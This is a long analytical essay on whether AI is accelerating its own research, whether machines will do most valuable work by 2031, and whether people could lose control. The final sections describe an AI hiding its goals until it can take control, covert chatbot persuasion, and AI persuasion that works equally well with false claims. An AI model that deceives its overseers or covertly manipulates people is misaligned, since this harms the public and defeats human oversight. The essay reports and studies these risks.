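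The estimate of a doubling is rough. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR got anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. Including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

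METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI's help. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train the models did not explain the change. It thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

Outsiders cannot check this part of the argument because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the redactions include METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit. Cotra works at METR but did not see the unredacted report.

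Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share was below 50%. METR had ruled out training compute, but companies also need chips to run experiments. If AI lets researchers test more ideas, Anthropic has a strong reason to buy more of those chips too. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to:

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

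In this model, doubling both inputs doubles the pace of progress. Doubling labour alone raises it by about 46% (2^0.55 ≈ 1.46), less than half as much. This is a good objection to the 80% figure, but AI still has a large role. If the company bought the extra chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI also indirectly caused the rest of the increase.

Cotra thinks researchers would need much more than a twofold boost to double the overall pace of AI progress. Software is only one source of progress, so it would have to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, labour would have to rise by a factor of 4 to 9, the square of that speedup. Faster research also uses up the easiest discoveries sooner, which brings Cotra's estimate to about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about twelvefold.

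Neither figure is reliable, because self-reports are weak evidence and Cotra's calculation is very sensitive to the assumed speedup in overall progress. If overall progress sped up by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2, the same steps give only about a threefold gain, before accounting for the discoveries that have run out. A threefold gain is also easier to believe than a tenfold one, which would be surprising when the best models fail at so much ordinary research work.

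### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra explains that the company reaches this threshold when it observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause.

In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it might soon meet this threshold. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its share sale, it said it had. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic decided this "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It said it was not relying on what it had observed from current models. One day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this.

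Anthropic's announcement is therefore a forecast and does not confirm METR's measurement. It still deserves some weight, because Anthropic has seen the redacted evidence and can face legal consequences for misleading investors in the document that contains the announcement.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

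### Will the acceleration sustain itself?

The pace of AI progress can keep rising by itself, instead of doubling once, only if new discoveries boost research faster than the remaining discoveries get harder to find.

The simplest version of this condition assumes that AI does all the research and that doubling software efficiency doubles the amount of research AI can do on the same chips. The pace of progress then depends on how much efficiency improves each time the cumulative amount of research doubles. If efficiency exactly doubles, progress continues at a steady exponential pace. If it more than doubles, each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last, and if it less than doubles, each takes longer.

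Scarce computing power makes the condition harder to meet. In the model Tadepalli uses, if the number of chips for experiments is fixed, doubling AI labour multiplies useful research by only 1.46. The table shows how long three successive doublings of software efficiency would take if the first took a year.

| When total research doubles, efficiency rises | Only labour matters | Chips for experiments are fixed |
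|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 12, 24, 48 months | 12, 33, 90 months |
| 2 times | 12, 12, 12 months | 12, 16, 22 months |
| 4 times | 12, 8.5, 6 months | 12, 11.6, 11.2 months |

With a fixed number of chips, progress barely accelerates even in the most optimistic row. Under that limit, it accelerates only if efficiency rises by a factor of more than about 3.5 each time total research doubles. But companies keep buying chips, so as long as they can afford more, the real outcome probably falls between the two columns.

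Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, set out a more general version of the condition:

a + (b × c) > 1

Here a is how much past improvements in software help or hinder the search for new ones, b is how much more capable models speed up that search, and c is how much better software raises capability. Each is the percentage change that follows from a 1% change in the input. With made-up values of a = 0.5, b = 0.5 and c = 0.8, a + bc is 0.9 and the acceleration fades. If b rises to 0.7, a + bc is 1.06 and the acceleration sustains itself. A fairly small increase in how useful AI is to researchers could therefore determine whether the acceleration lasts.

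Past evidence supports those who doubt that AI progress will run away. In industries from farming to computer chips, companies have needed ever more research to keep improving at the same rate. Studies of software have also found that past discoveries alone do not sustain acceleration, so the case for a runaway process depends on the help that AI itself provides.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated that each extra point on Epoch's capability index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for AI progress to enter self-sustaining acceleration. Reports from AI engineers suggested the gain had been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. The researchers considered the calculation very uncertain, partly because AI companies publish little of the data it requires. They also found that the gain per point had been increasing, and they did not rule out self-sustaining acceleration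 in the near future.

METR's assessment, published seven weeks later, strengthened the other side by finding no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Cotra argued that if the speed-up compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) reached a similar view in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, another name for the loop.) But one year of faster progress cannot show whether the speed-up compounds, because a company that bought many more chips and gave its staff much better coding tools could see the same doubling and then level off.

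### Can AI choose the right experiments?

If chips are the bottleneck, AI could ease it by reaching the same results with fewer experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) was based on this idea. It tested what researchers call taste, the judgement involved in choosing and interpreting experiments, by giving AI models and 24 human experts eight AI research problems, such as choosing which text to train a small model on. The models and experts only designed experiments and drew conclusions. The same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone, with a limit of 40 hours on one chip.

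Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt at each problem, so a score that took the expert 40 hours of computing would take the model about 17. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before.

This is strong evidence that AI can help with a part of research that many people expected humans to keep doing for longer. But the quality of the models' final results doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no such acceleration. The newest models mostly reached good answers sooner, which helps a company short of chips but may not lead to discoveries it would otherwise have missed.

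Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' submissions for originality and found none with a truly new component. Most combined or adjusted published methods. The human experts did not invent anything new either, so the test may not have required invention. The models had some weaknesses that the best humans lacked. For example, Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to see whether an improvement was due to luck, whereas the strongest human researchers checked for this from the start.

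The test was also easier than real research because the models could see how well they were doing. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the expert's to 0.54. With so few problems, that drop could be due to chance, and the experts never attempted the version with hidden scoring.

Jaffe and Sherburn added these results to Cunningham and colleagues' model to see how they would affect the feedback loop. In a company where AI directed every experiment and no research money went to people, progress would sustain itself across most of the plausible range. If a third of the money still went to human researchers, progress would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all if experiments took more than about 30% of spending. Jaffe and Sherburn called these projections naive extrapolations. The projections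 assume that what holds on one chip also holds across a company's data centres, which nobody has tested.

TasteVal does not measure whether AI can choose which problems are worth solving, and the evidence for that ability is weaker. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The models picked similar broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. The test is imperfect because a good idea might be one that nobody published.

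Anthropic instead asked models to choose between pairs of AI safety proposals. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for people. Newer models did no better in November, according to Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026). Judging what to work on may be one of the last parts of the research cycle to speed up.

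### Mathematics and computer science

In October 2026, AI produced major results in mathematics and computer science, the two fields through which Dalrymple expected it to improve itself.

OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles two other famous problems in every dimension, including the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space is needed to turn a needle around. OpenAI announced the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The models found it on 18 October, and a version a computer could check was ready the next day.

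An internal Anthropic model refuted two long-standing assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems. The first was that checking whether any three numbers in a list of length n add up to zero, a problem called 3SUM, must take roughly n² steps. The second was that finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of n points (APSP) must take about n³ steps. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) simplifies and strengthens the model's proof, reducing the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

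Neither result makes AI cheaper or more capable. For a list of a million numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves about 1% of the steps, even if the new method has no extra overhead. The list would need about 10^376 numbers to halve the work, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The result is of theoretical importance because researchers had used these assumptions to argue that many other problems could not be solved faster.

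The results show that AI can now do some of the hardest work in the fields Dalrymple named. But proofs suit AI unusually well, because a computer can check them and writing them does not require experiments. To find out whether a new training method works, a company usually has to train a model with it, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one.

If mathematics and theory took up a tenth of the research cycle, doing them instantly would speed up the cycle by only 11%. That figure includes only the time saved on work people would have done anyway. AI could make a much bigger difference by finding a training method that people would have missed, but neither of October's proofs produced one.

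## Will machines do most economically valuable work within five years?

Machines will probably not be doing most economically valuable work by January 2031, when Dalrymple's longer forecast ends, though AI may well be able to do most desk tasks better and more cheaply than people by then. Robots are still too expensive for almost all physical jobs, and in offices the tasks AI does badly limit what employers gain from the tasks it does well.

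The forecast looks less far-fetched now than when he made it. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 completed 41% of a set of freelance projects to a standard a client would accept, compared with 2.5% for the best system of late 2025.

### What the forecast requires

Dalrymple's wording resembles OpenAI's definition of artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in EconoTimes, 2026). But that definition only requires machines to be able to do the work better than humans, while Dalrymple said they will be doing it. Whether they do also depends on what they cost, what the law allows and whether customers want them.

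Robots can do far more physical work than they can do at a competitive price. According to Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), about 80% of US job tasks, measured by working time, are exposed to either robots or language models. That would already count as "most", though the measure is loose because it includes work that robots can do only in controlled surroundings. However, robots were cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3% of job tasks.

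"Most" could also refer to the number of tasks, the hours they take or the pay for them. Suppose a tax adviser charges £1,000 for a complicated return that takes ten hours and involves ten tasks.

| Part of the job | Tasks | Hours | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting and entering records | 8 | 4 | £100 |
| Judging disputed items and answering for the result | 2 | 6 | £900 |
| Machine's share if it does only the records | 80% | 40% | 10% |

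If a machine does 80% of an adviser's tasks, but the other 20% account for £900 of a £1,000 fee, the adviser still does 90% of the work by value. If the machine's part then costs only £5, the client pays £905 and more than 99% of it goes to the adviser. Because machines' share of spending shrinks as they get cheaper, even when they do the same tasks, a fair test of the forecast would value each task at what people earned for it in 2026. Pay is also the most relevant measure for anyone worried that people will lose influence along with their economic value.

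The adviser's job is not necessarily safe. Each return now takes six hours instead of ten, so three advisers can do the work of five. All five stay busy only if lower prices bring in enough new clients. Otherwise, two have to find other work, and competition for the remaining clients may push the £900 down.

The forecast is also demanding because Dalrymple said machines would be both better and cheaper. In the two best-known tests of AI on paid work, a tie with a professional counts as a success, which is a slightly easier standard than his.

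### Why two tests of paid work disagree

In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals on 84.9% of the tasks in the GDPval test. On the Remote Labor Index, a test made up of freelance projects, it succeeded on 6.3%. In both tests, graders compare the model's finished work with a professional's, so the gap probably comes mostly from the choice of tasks.

GDPval, OpenAI's own test, uses tasks based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). The tasks cover 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product. Scores have risen quickly. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 13.7%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*, and GPT-5 scored nearly three times as high.

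By April 2026, OpenAI was reporting GDPval scores of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 Pro, a version meant for harder problems, scored slightly lower than GPT-5.5, which suggests the test no longer separates the best models well. OpenAI published no GDPval score when it announced GPT-6 Astra.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from 240 projects collected from freelancers on Upwork, a site where clients hire people for one-off jobs (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). The projects include architecture, animation, 3D design and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Three human evaluators vote on whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's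 version as at least as good as the professional's.

Many of these projects require a worker to operate specialised software and deliver several files that fit together. In one, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows that GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. Scale AI found that 46% of the failures it analysed in earlier systems involved poor quality and 36% involved incomplete work, such as missing files or videos that stopped early.

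That bathroom also shows why checking AI's work is expensive. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and set it to match human evaluators' scores for earlier models, but it then gave GPT-5.5 17.9%, almost three times the human evaluators' score. An AI that cannot use 3D software properly also cannot tell whether another AI has done so, and a client who relied on such a judge would pay for a lot of bad work.

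### How fast the freelance scores are rising

The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026, when the evaluators tested Claude Fable 5. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November, in comparisons that Anthropic published. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%.

The top score therefore doubled about every three months over the year. It can double only once more, to 83%, and the last few projects may be much harder than the first. But the score rose from near zero to almost half in about 13 months, and the forecast has more than four years left.

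The trend in METR's time horizons is a poor guide to when AI will be able to do this kind of work, because models did no worse on Remote Labor Index projects that took people longer. They could finish some hours-long coding and digital art projects in minutes, but they failed at some jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music.

It is less clear that AI is cheaper. The evaluators let Fable 5 spend up to $150 of computing on each project. If it had always spent the full amount, the cost for each acceptable result would have been:

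$150 / 0.158 ≈ $950

With the same budget and Fable 5.2's success rate, the cost falls to about $363, which is still above the median human price of $200 but well below the average of $633. The actual computing cost is lower because most projects finish under the limit, but the calculation leaves out the cost of paying someone to check every result to find the 41% worth keeping.

A score of 41% also does not mean that AI can do 41% of remote jobs, because the index excludes work that involves talking to clients and projects whose results take a long time to judge. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed both tests in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and concluded that even high scores would not imply that AI could automate a whole profession, because the tests' tasks are well defined and self-contained. Epoch's unsuccessful trials of AI on its own employees' work support this conclusion.

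Nobody has tested AI on most kinds of work. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matches 29 AI benchmarks to an official list of 18,797 job tasks and finds that the benchmarks cover 924, or about 5%. They cover 29 of 36 computing and mathematics occupations, but only 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations. Mercor sells its services to AI developers and so benefits from demand for more tests, but the gaps are too big for that to matter much.

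In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue that trying to cover the whole economy is a mistake. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields, such as chip design, finance and software. The best model scores 12% on the test they built for those fields. If they are right, AI companies could become extremely profitable while machines still did a small share of all tasks, so large revenues would be weak evidence that Dalrymple's forecast was coming true.

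### Robots and driverless cars

The forecast is much harder to meet if it includes physical work. Anthropic estimates that robots can do three-quarters of physical tasks in the US, and that the tasks they can do take up 34% of working hours. This implies that physical work accounts for about 45% of all hours. If people kept doing all of it, AI would have to do about 90% of the remaining work for machines to account for most working hours. Measured by pay, the required share would be lower, because the jobs that robots can do tend to pay less.

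The main obstacle is the price of robots. Anthropic estimates that if robots keep getting cheaper at the past rate, they will take 40 years to become cost-competitive on 10% of job tasks. AI could speed this up by letting cheaper robots do more. For example, Hinchcliffe reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a simulated test of controlling two robot arms, more than twice GPT-6 Astra's score. But factories would still have to build an enormous number of robots in about four years.

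The driverless taxis run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, are a good example of machines doing a physical job well. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). The company did the analysis itself, but a gap that large is good evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers on the roads where they operate.

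Being better than people at a job is not enough for a machine to take it over quickly. In 2009, Google started the self-driving car project that became Waymo, which now gives more than half a million rides a week. If a full-time taxi driver gives 80 rides a week, that is the work of about 6,000 drivers, while millions of people in the United States drive for a living.

Rare failures are part of the reason. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which says nobody was hurt, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had issued two safety recalls, one of them without a fix yet, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). Authorities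 can deal with a taxi driver's strange mistake by dealing with that driver, but they have a reason to stop thousands of cars at once if all of them run the same software.

AI should spread faster in desk work, because a company can start using a new model the day it comes out. Even there, adoption lagged behind the industry's claims, according to Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis research described in *A New Report Reveals Why Robots Aren’t Taking Your Job Anytime Soon* (Potts, 2026).

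### Jobs and output in 2026

The clearest sign that AI is replacing workers comes from young Americans. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% lower than among their peers. They did not find that AI was pushing out workers in general.

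A comparison like this can make an ordinary downturn look like an effect of AI if the exposed jobs, such as programming, were already heading for a slump. Studies from other countries help a little. In *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026), the Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but could not detect a fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Young people in Canada also had a harder time getting jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something other than AI contributed.

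The French and American results are consistent if employers are keeping their current staff and hiring fewer beginners. Beginners often do the simpler tasks, like entering the tax adviser's records, so they would be affected first. Hiring fewer of them could also hurt employers later, because people usually learn the harder parts of a job by starting with the easy ones.

Layoffs are a weaker sign. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, as Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers typically lay off more than 1.5 million people a month. The true number could be higher or lower, since some companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway and others may not disclose that AI was the reason. Goldman also estimated that data centres had raised construction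 employment by 319,000 jobs above its trend, though many of those jobs will end when construction finishes.

Evidence on output shows why fast progress on individual tasks has not had a larger effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes each developer proposed doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise. This is impressive, but developers under that order could also have raised the count by splitting the same work into smaller changes.

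Demirer, Musolff and Yang measured what happened further along. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). If coding became 2.8 times as fast and the whole process only 1.3 times as fast, coding was about 36% of the process:

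1 / (0.64 + 0.36/2.8) ≈ 1.3

Even if AI wrote code instantly, releases would rise by only about 56%. This calculation is crude because it uses the highest figure for coding and assumes that nobody reorganises the rest of the work. Companies will reorganise it, but that usually takes longer than buying a new tool.

AI may be creating some work on Upwork, where the projects in the Remote Labor Index came from. *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study by OpenAI and Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets. Their fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher and their hourly contracts involved about 41% more hours, but they offered only 1.5% more an hour, according to Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026). These figures compare different projects, so they do not show that AI caused the extra work. The price and hours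 data also end in April, before the models with the highest scores on the index were released.

### What forecasters expect

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, most of whom gave much later dates than Dalrymple. Their combined forecast was a 10% chance that unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. When the question was worded in terms of automating every occupation, the 50% date was 2116, almost 70 years later. Because the wording made such a large difference, the exact dates deserve little weight.

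Dalrymple said only "most" tasks, which makes his forecast easier to meet, but he also said machines would actually be doing them, which makes it harder. The survey also took place in late 2023, before AI could do most of what it can do now.

The economist Daron Acemoglu is much more sceptical. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated that AI could affect about 20% of work tasks and that it would be worth using for about 23% of those within ten years, or less than 5% of all tasks. But the 23% comes from research on computer vision done before AI agents could work alone for hours. His distinction between what AI can do and what is worth paying for is still useful, and Anthropic's estimates for robots show a similar gap between the two.

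Some forecasts of slow progress have already failed. In June 2026, Udari Madhushani Sehwag, a head of research at Scale AI who helped create the Remote Labor Index, did not expect agents to improve quickly, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *AI Agent表現不如預期 新研究揭不到5%任務能獨力完成* (2026). The best score on the index was then 4.17%, and it almost quadrupled within weeks.

Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch, holds a view closer to Dalrymple's. Hong and colleagues report that he tried to get AI to do his own work and it failed every task, but he predicted that this would change by the end of the decade. His forecast is about AI's ability to do one kind of desk work, and Dalrymple's claim is easiest to believe in that form.

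### What to look for by 2028

For desk work, the forecast would be on track if human evaluators accepted at least 80% of AI's work on new freelance projects by the end of 2028, and if using AI and paying someone to check its work cost less than hiring a freelancer. AI would also need to succeed at work the current index leaves out, such as dealing with a client who changes the brief halfway through. If scores stalled at around 60%, or rose only on projects similar to those the models were trained on, even the weaker claim that AI could do most desk tasks by 2031 would be doubtful.

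Economic data would be better evidence that machines were doing the work. If Dalrymple is right, employment in the most exposed occupations should by then be falling for experienced workers as well as beginners, while those industries produce at least as much as before. A fall in both jobs and output would look more like a recession. Software releases should also be catching up with the growth in code. If young people's employment recovers as soon as overall hiring does, the 19% gap would be much weaker evidence for his view.

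Overall unemployment is less useful because it could stay low even if the forecast came true, provided that displaced workers found other things to do. The US rate was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026).

For physical work, the figure to watch is the share of job tasks on which robots are cost-competitive, which Anthropic puts at 0.3%. To reach even 10% by January 2031, that share would have to double about every ten months, which would put it near 2% at the end of 2028. If it is still below 1% then, machines will almost certainly not be doing most physical work by Dalrymple's date, and AI would have to do nearly all the desk work for his forecast to come true when measured by hours worked.

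## If machines outcompete people, do people lose control?

Machines that are better than people at everything will not automatically take control from them, because people already direct workers, experts and machines that outperform them. The more serious danger is slower and comes from governments and companies, which look after people partly because they need people's work and would have less reason to do so if AI did that work instead.

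AI has already overtaken people at persuasion. In 2026, researchers found that it changed more minds than champion debaters did in text conversations, but there is little evidence that it sways voters outside experiments.

### From better performance to lost control

Dalrymple's remarks to the Guardian amount to this argument:

1. AI will be able to do everything people do to get things done in the world.
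2. It will do those things better than people.
3. People control their civilisation only while they are dominant in certain domains.
4. People will therefore lose control of their civilisation.

Dalrymple did not list the domains he meant. The obvious candidates are economic production, military force, science, persuasion and administration, since a group that falls behind in all of these cannot pay for what it wants or defend it. AI has progressed unevenly across them, and by late 2026 it was far stronger in mathematics and hacking than in ordinary office work.

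Even if AI led in every one of these domains, people would not necessarily lose control. People can be "dominant" in a domain by beating machines unaided or by leading with their help. They lost the first kind of dominance in lifting and arithmetic long ago and stayed in charge. Better AI increases the second kind, provided it keeps doing what people want. The argument therefore depends on the further premise that people will stop being able to direct AI's abilities towards their own ends.

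### Why institutions serve people

*Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the best case for that premise. The paper, co-written by Dalrymple's successor Nora Ammann, argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small improvements in AI, without any AI system trying to seize power.

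People influence institutions openly by voting, buying things and going to court. They also have influence because institutions cannot run without them, which gives even a selfish ruler a reason to keep people healthy, educated and fairly content.

| Domain | What people can do while institutions need them |
|---|---|
| Production | Strike, or stop earning the wages that governments tax |
| Military force | Refuse to fire on a crowd |
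| Administration | Resign, leak documents or ignore an unlawful order |
| Science | Refuse to work on a weapon, or move abroad |
| Persuasion | Decline to campaign for a cause they dislike |

AI could weaken all of these without anyone intending it. A company might replace staff with cheaper AI, a ministry might use AI to draft laws faster, and an army might buy autonomous drones because its enemy has them. Each decision may be sensible by itself. People could still vote, but a government that ignored the result would no longer have to fear a general strike or a mutiny.

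When people lose control in one domain, they can also lose it faster in another. A company with few employees has less reason to lobby for policies that help workers, and a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has more reason to listen to them.

Oil states are a partial test of what happens when a government needs its people less. Political scientists have long argued that governments funded by oil depend less on taxpayers and give them less say. Norway is the usual counterexample. It had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and kept them afterwards, which suggests that good institutions can survive when the state needs its citizens' taxes less. But Norway still needed Norwegians to run its hospitals, courts and army, so its example doesn't show whether those institutions would survive if machines could do that work too.

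In the older and better-known scenario, an AI system with its own goals hides them until it is strong enough, then takes control quickly. Catching that system in time would prevent the disaster, but it would do little against gradual disempowerment, in which the AI may be obedient and the pressure comes from competition between companies and between states. *Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique from August 2026, compares the two kinds of scenario and notes that the gradual accounts all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while institutions still needed many people, those people would keep some of their bargaining power.

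### What happened when AI overtook people at persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

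| Persuader | Shift in opinion compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a tournament of 1,154 online workers | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

The debaters had a fair chance. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a £1,000 prize. In coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, AI raised about 21p more per person and professional fundraisers about 7p more.

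AI won mainly by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

When the researchers contacted participants again in September, five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was too small to detect.

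AI has less influence on people who have not agreed to argue with it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, the chatbot had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation.

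Joshua Kalla, who worked on that experiment, also co-wrote a study in March with more alarming results. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign adverts in surveys of 19,145 people. The findings are compatible because survey participants have agreed to pay attention, while a real chatbot cannot make its users sit through a political argument.

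Campaigns ran into this problem in the 2026 US midterms. One reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbots, according to Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*. Suppose those who replied were as easy to persuade as Hackenburg and colleagues' participants. The average shift across all the targeted voters would then be:

0.017 × 12.9 ≈ 0.2 points

If the effect faded at the same rate, about 0.03 points would remain months later.

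Tadepalli also points out that Republicans paid for about 90% of the spending on AI-generated adverts, yet polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. This is a weak reason to doubt that AI persuasion changed the result, since many other things can move an election by four points and adverts work differently from conversations. The low response rate is a much better reason.

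Voters in the experiments kept their independence mostly by not replying. Managers and officials who ask AI for advice are different because they start the conversation and want an answer. If they let AI make the decision, it does not have to persuade them. The experiments are therefore reassuring about AI gaining power through persuasion, but they provide little evidence about the power people might hand over for convenience.

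They also leave open who would benefit. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that influence could go to whoever can afford the most persuasive AI, or to the companies that build it and decide which positions it argues for. Either way, some people would gain power over others.

### Can owners control AI that is more capable than they are?

Being better at a job rarely gives someone authority over their employer. Shareholders who could not run an airline can dismiss its chief executive, and elected ministers give orders to generals who know far more about war. If people own the AI, they might keep control in the same way.

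*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough online notes, applies this to an economy in which human labour has no value. If AI systems cannot own anything, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems do earn wages, companies can keep making more systems until wages barely cover running costs, or governments can tax the wages heavily. The author thinks extreme concentration of power among a few people is about ten times more likely than aligned AI disempowering everyone.

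This is a good objection to the claim that all humans will lose control, but it doesn't show that most people would keep it. If a few hundred owners directed the world's AI, humans would still be in charge, but nearly everyone would have lost the bargaining power that came from their work.

Even the owners would be less secure than today's shareholders, who rely on other people to keep managers honest. Auditors check the accounts, rival candidates compete for the chief executive's job, and judges enforce shareholders' rights. If copies of one AI model did the managing, auditing and judging, a flaw in that model could affect all three. Owners would need good evidence that the model was aligned, and Dalrymple doubted that the science to provide it would arrive in time.

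Competition could also punish careful owners. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* includes the author's own attempt to make the opposing case as strong as possible. In it, about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs compete, and customers increasingly choose AI that flatters them and gives them an advantage over other people. Owners who insist on truthful, closely supervised AI lose ground. Suppose they start with half of all wealth and earn 5% a year, while everyone else earns 10%. After 30 years, their share has fallen to:

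1.05^30 / (1.05^30 + 1.10^30) ≈ 20%

Thirty years is also a long time for governments to notice and respond, especially with capable AI to help them. The author gives this as a reason to worry more about sudden takeovers, where a response may come too late. But a slow problem can be hard to reverse if the people who profit from it gain political power in the meantime, as oil and tobacco companies did.

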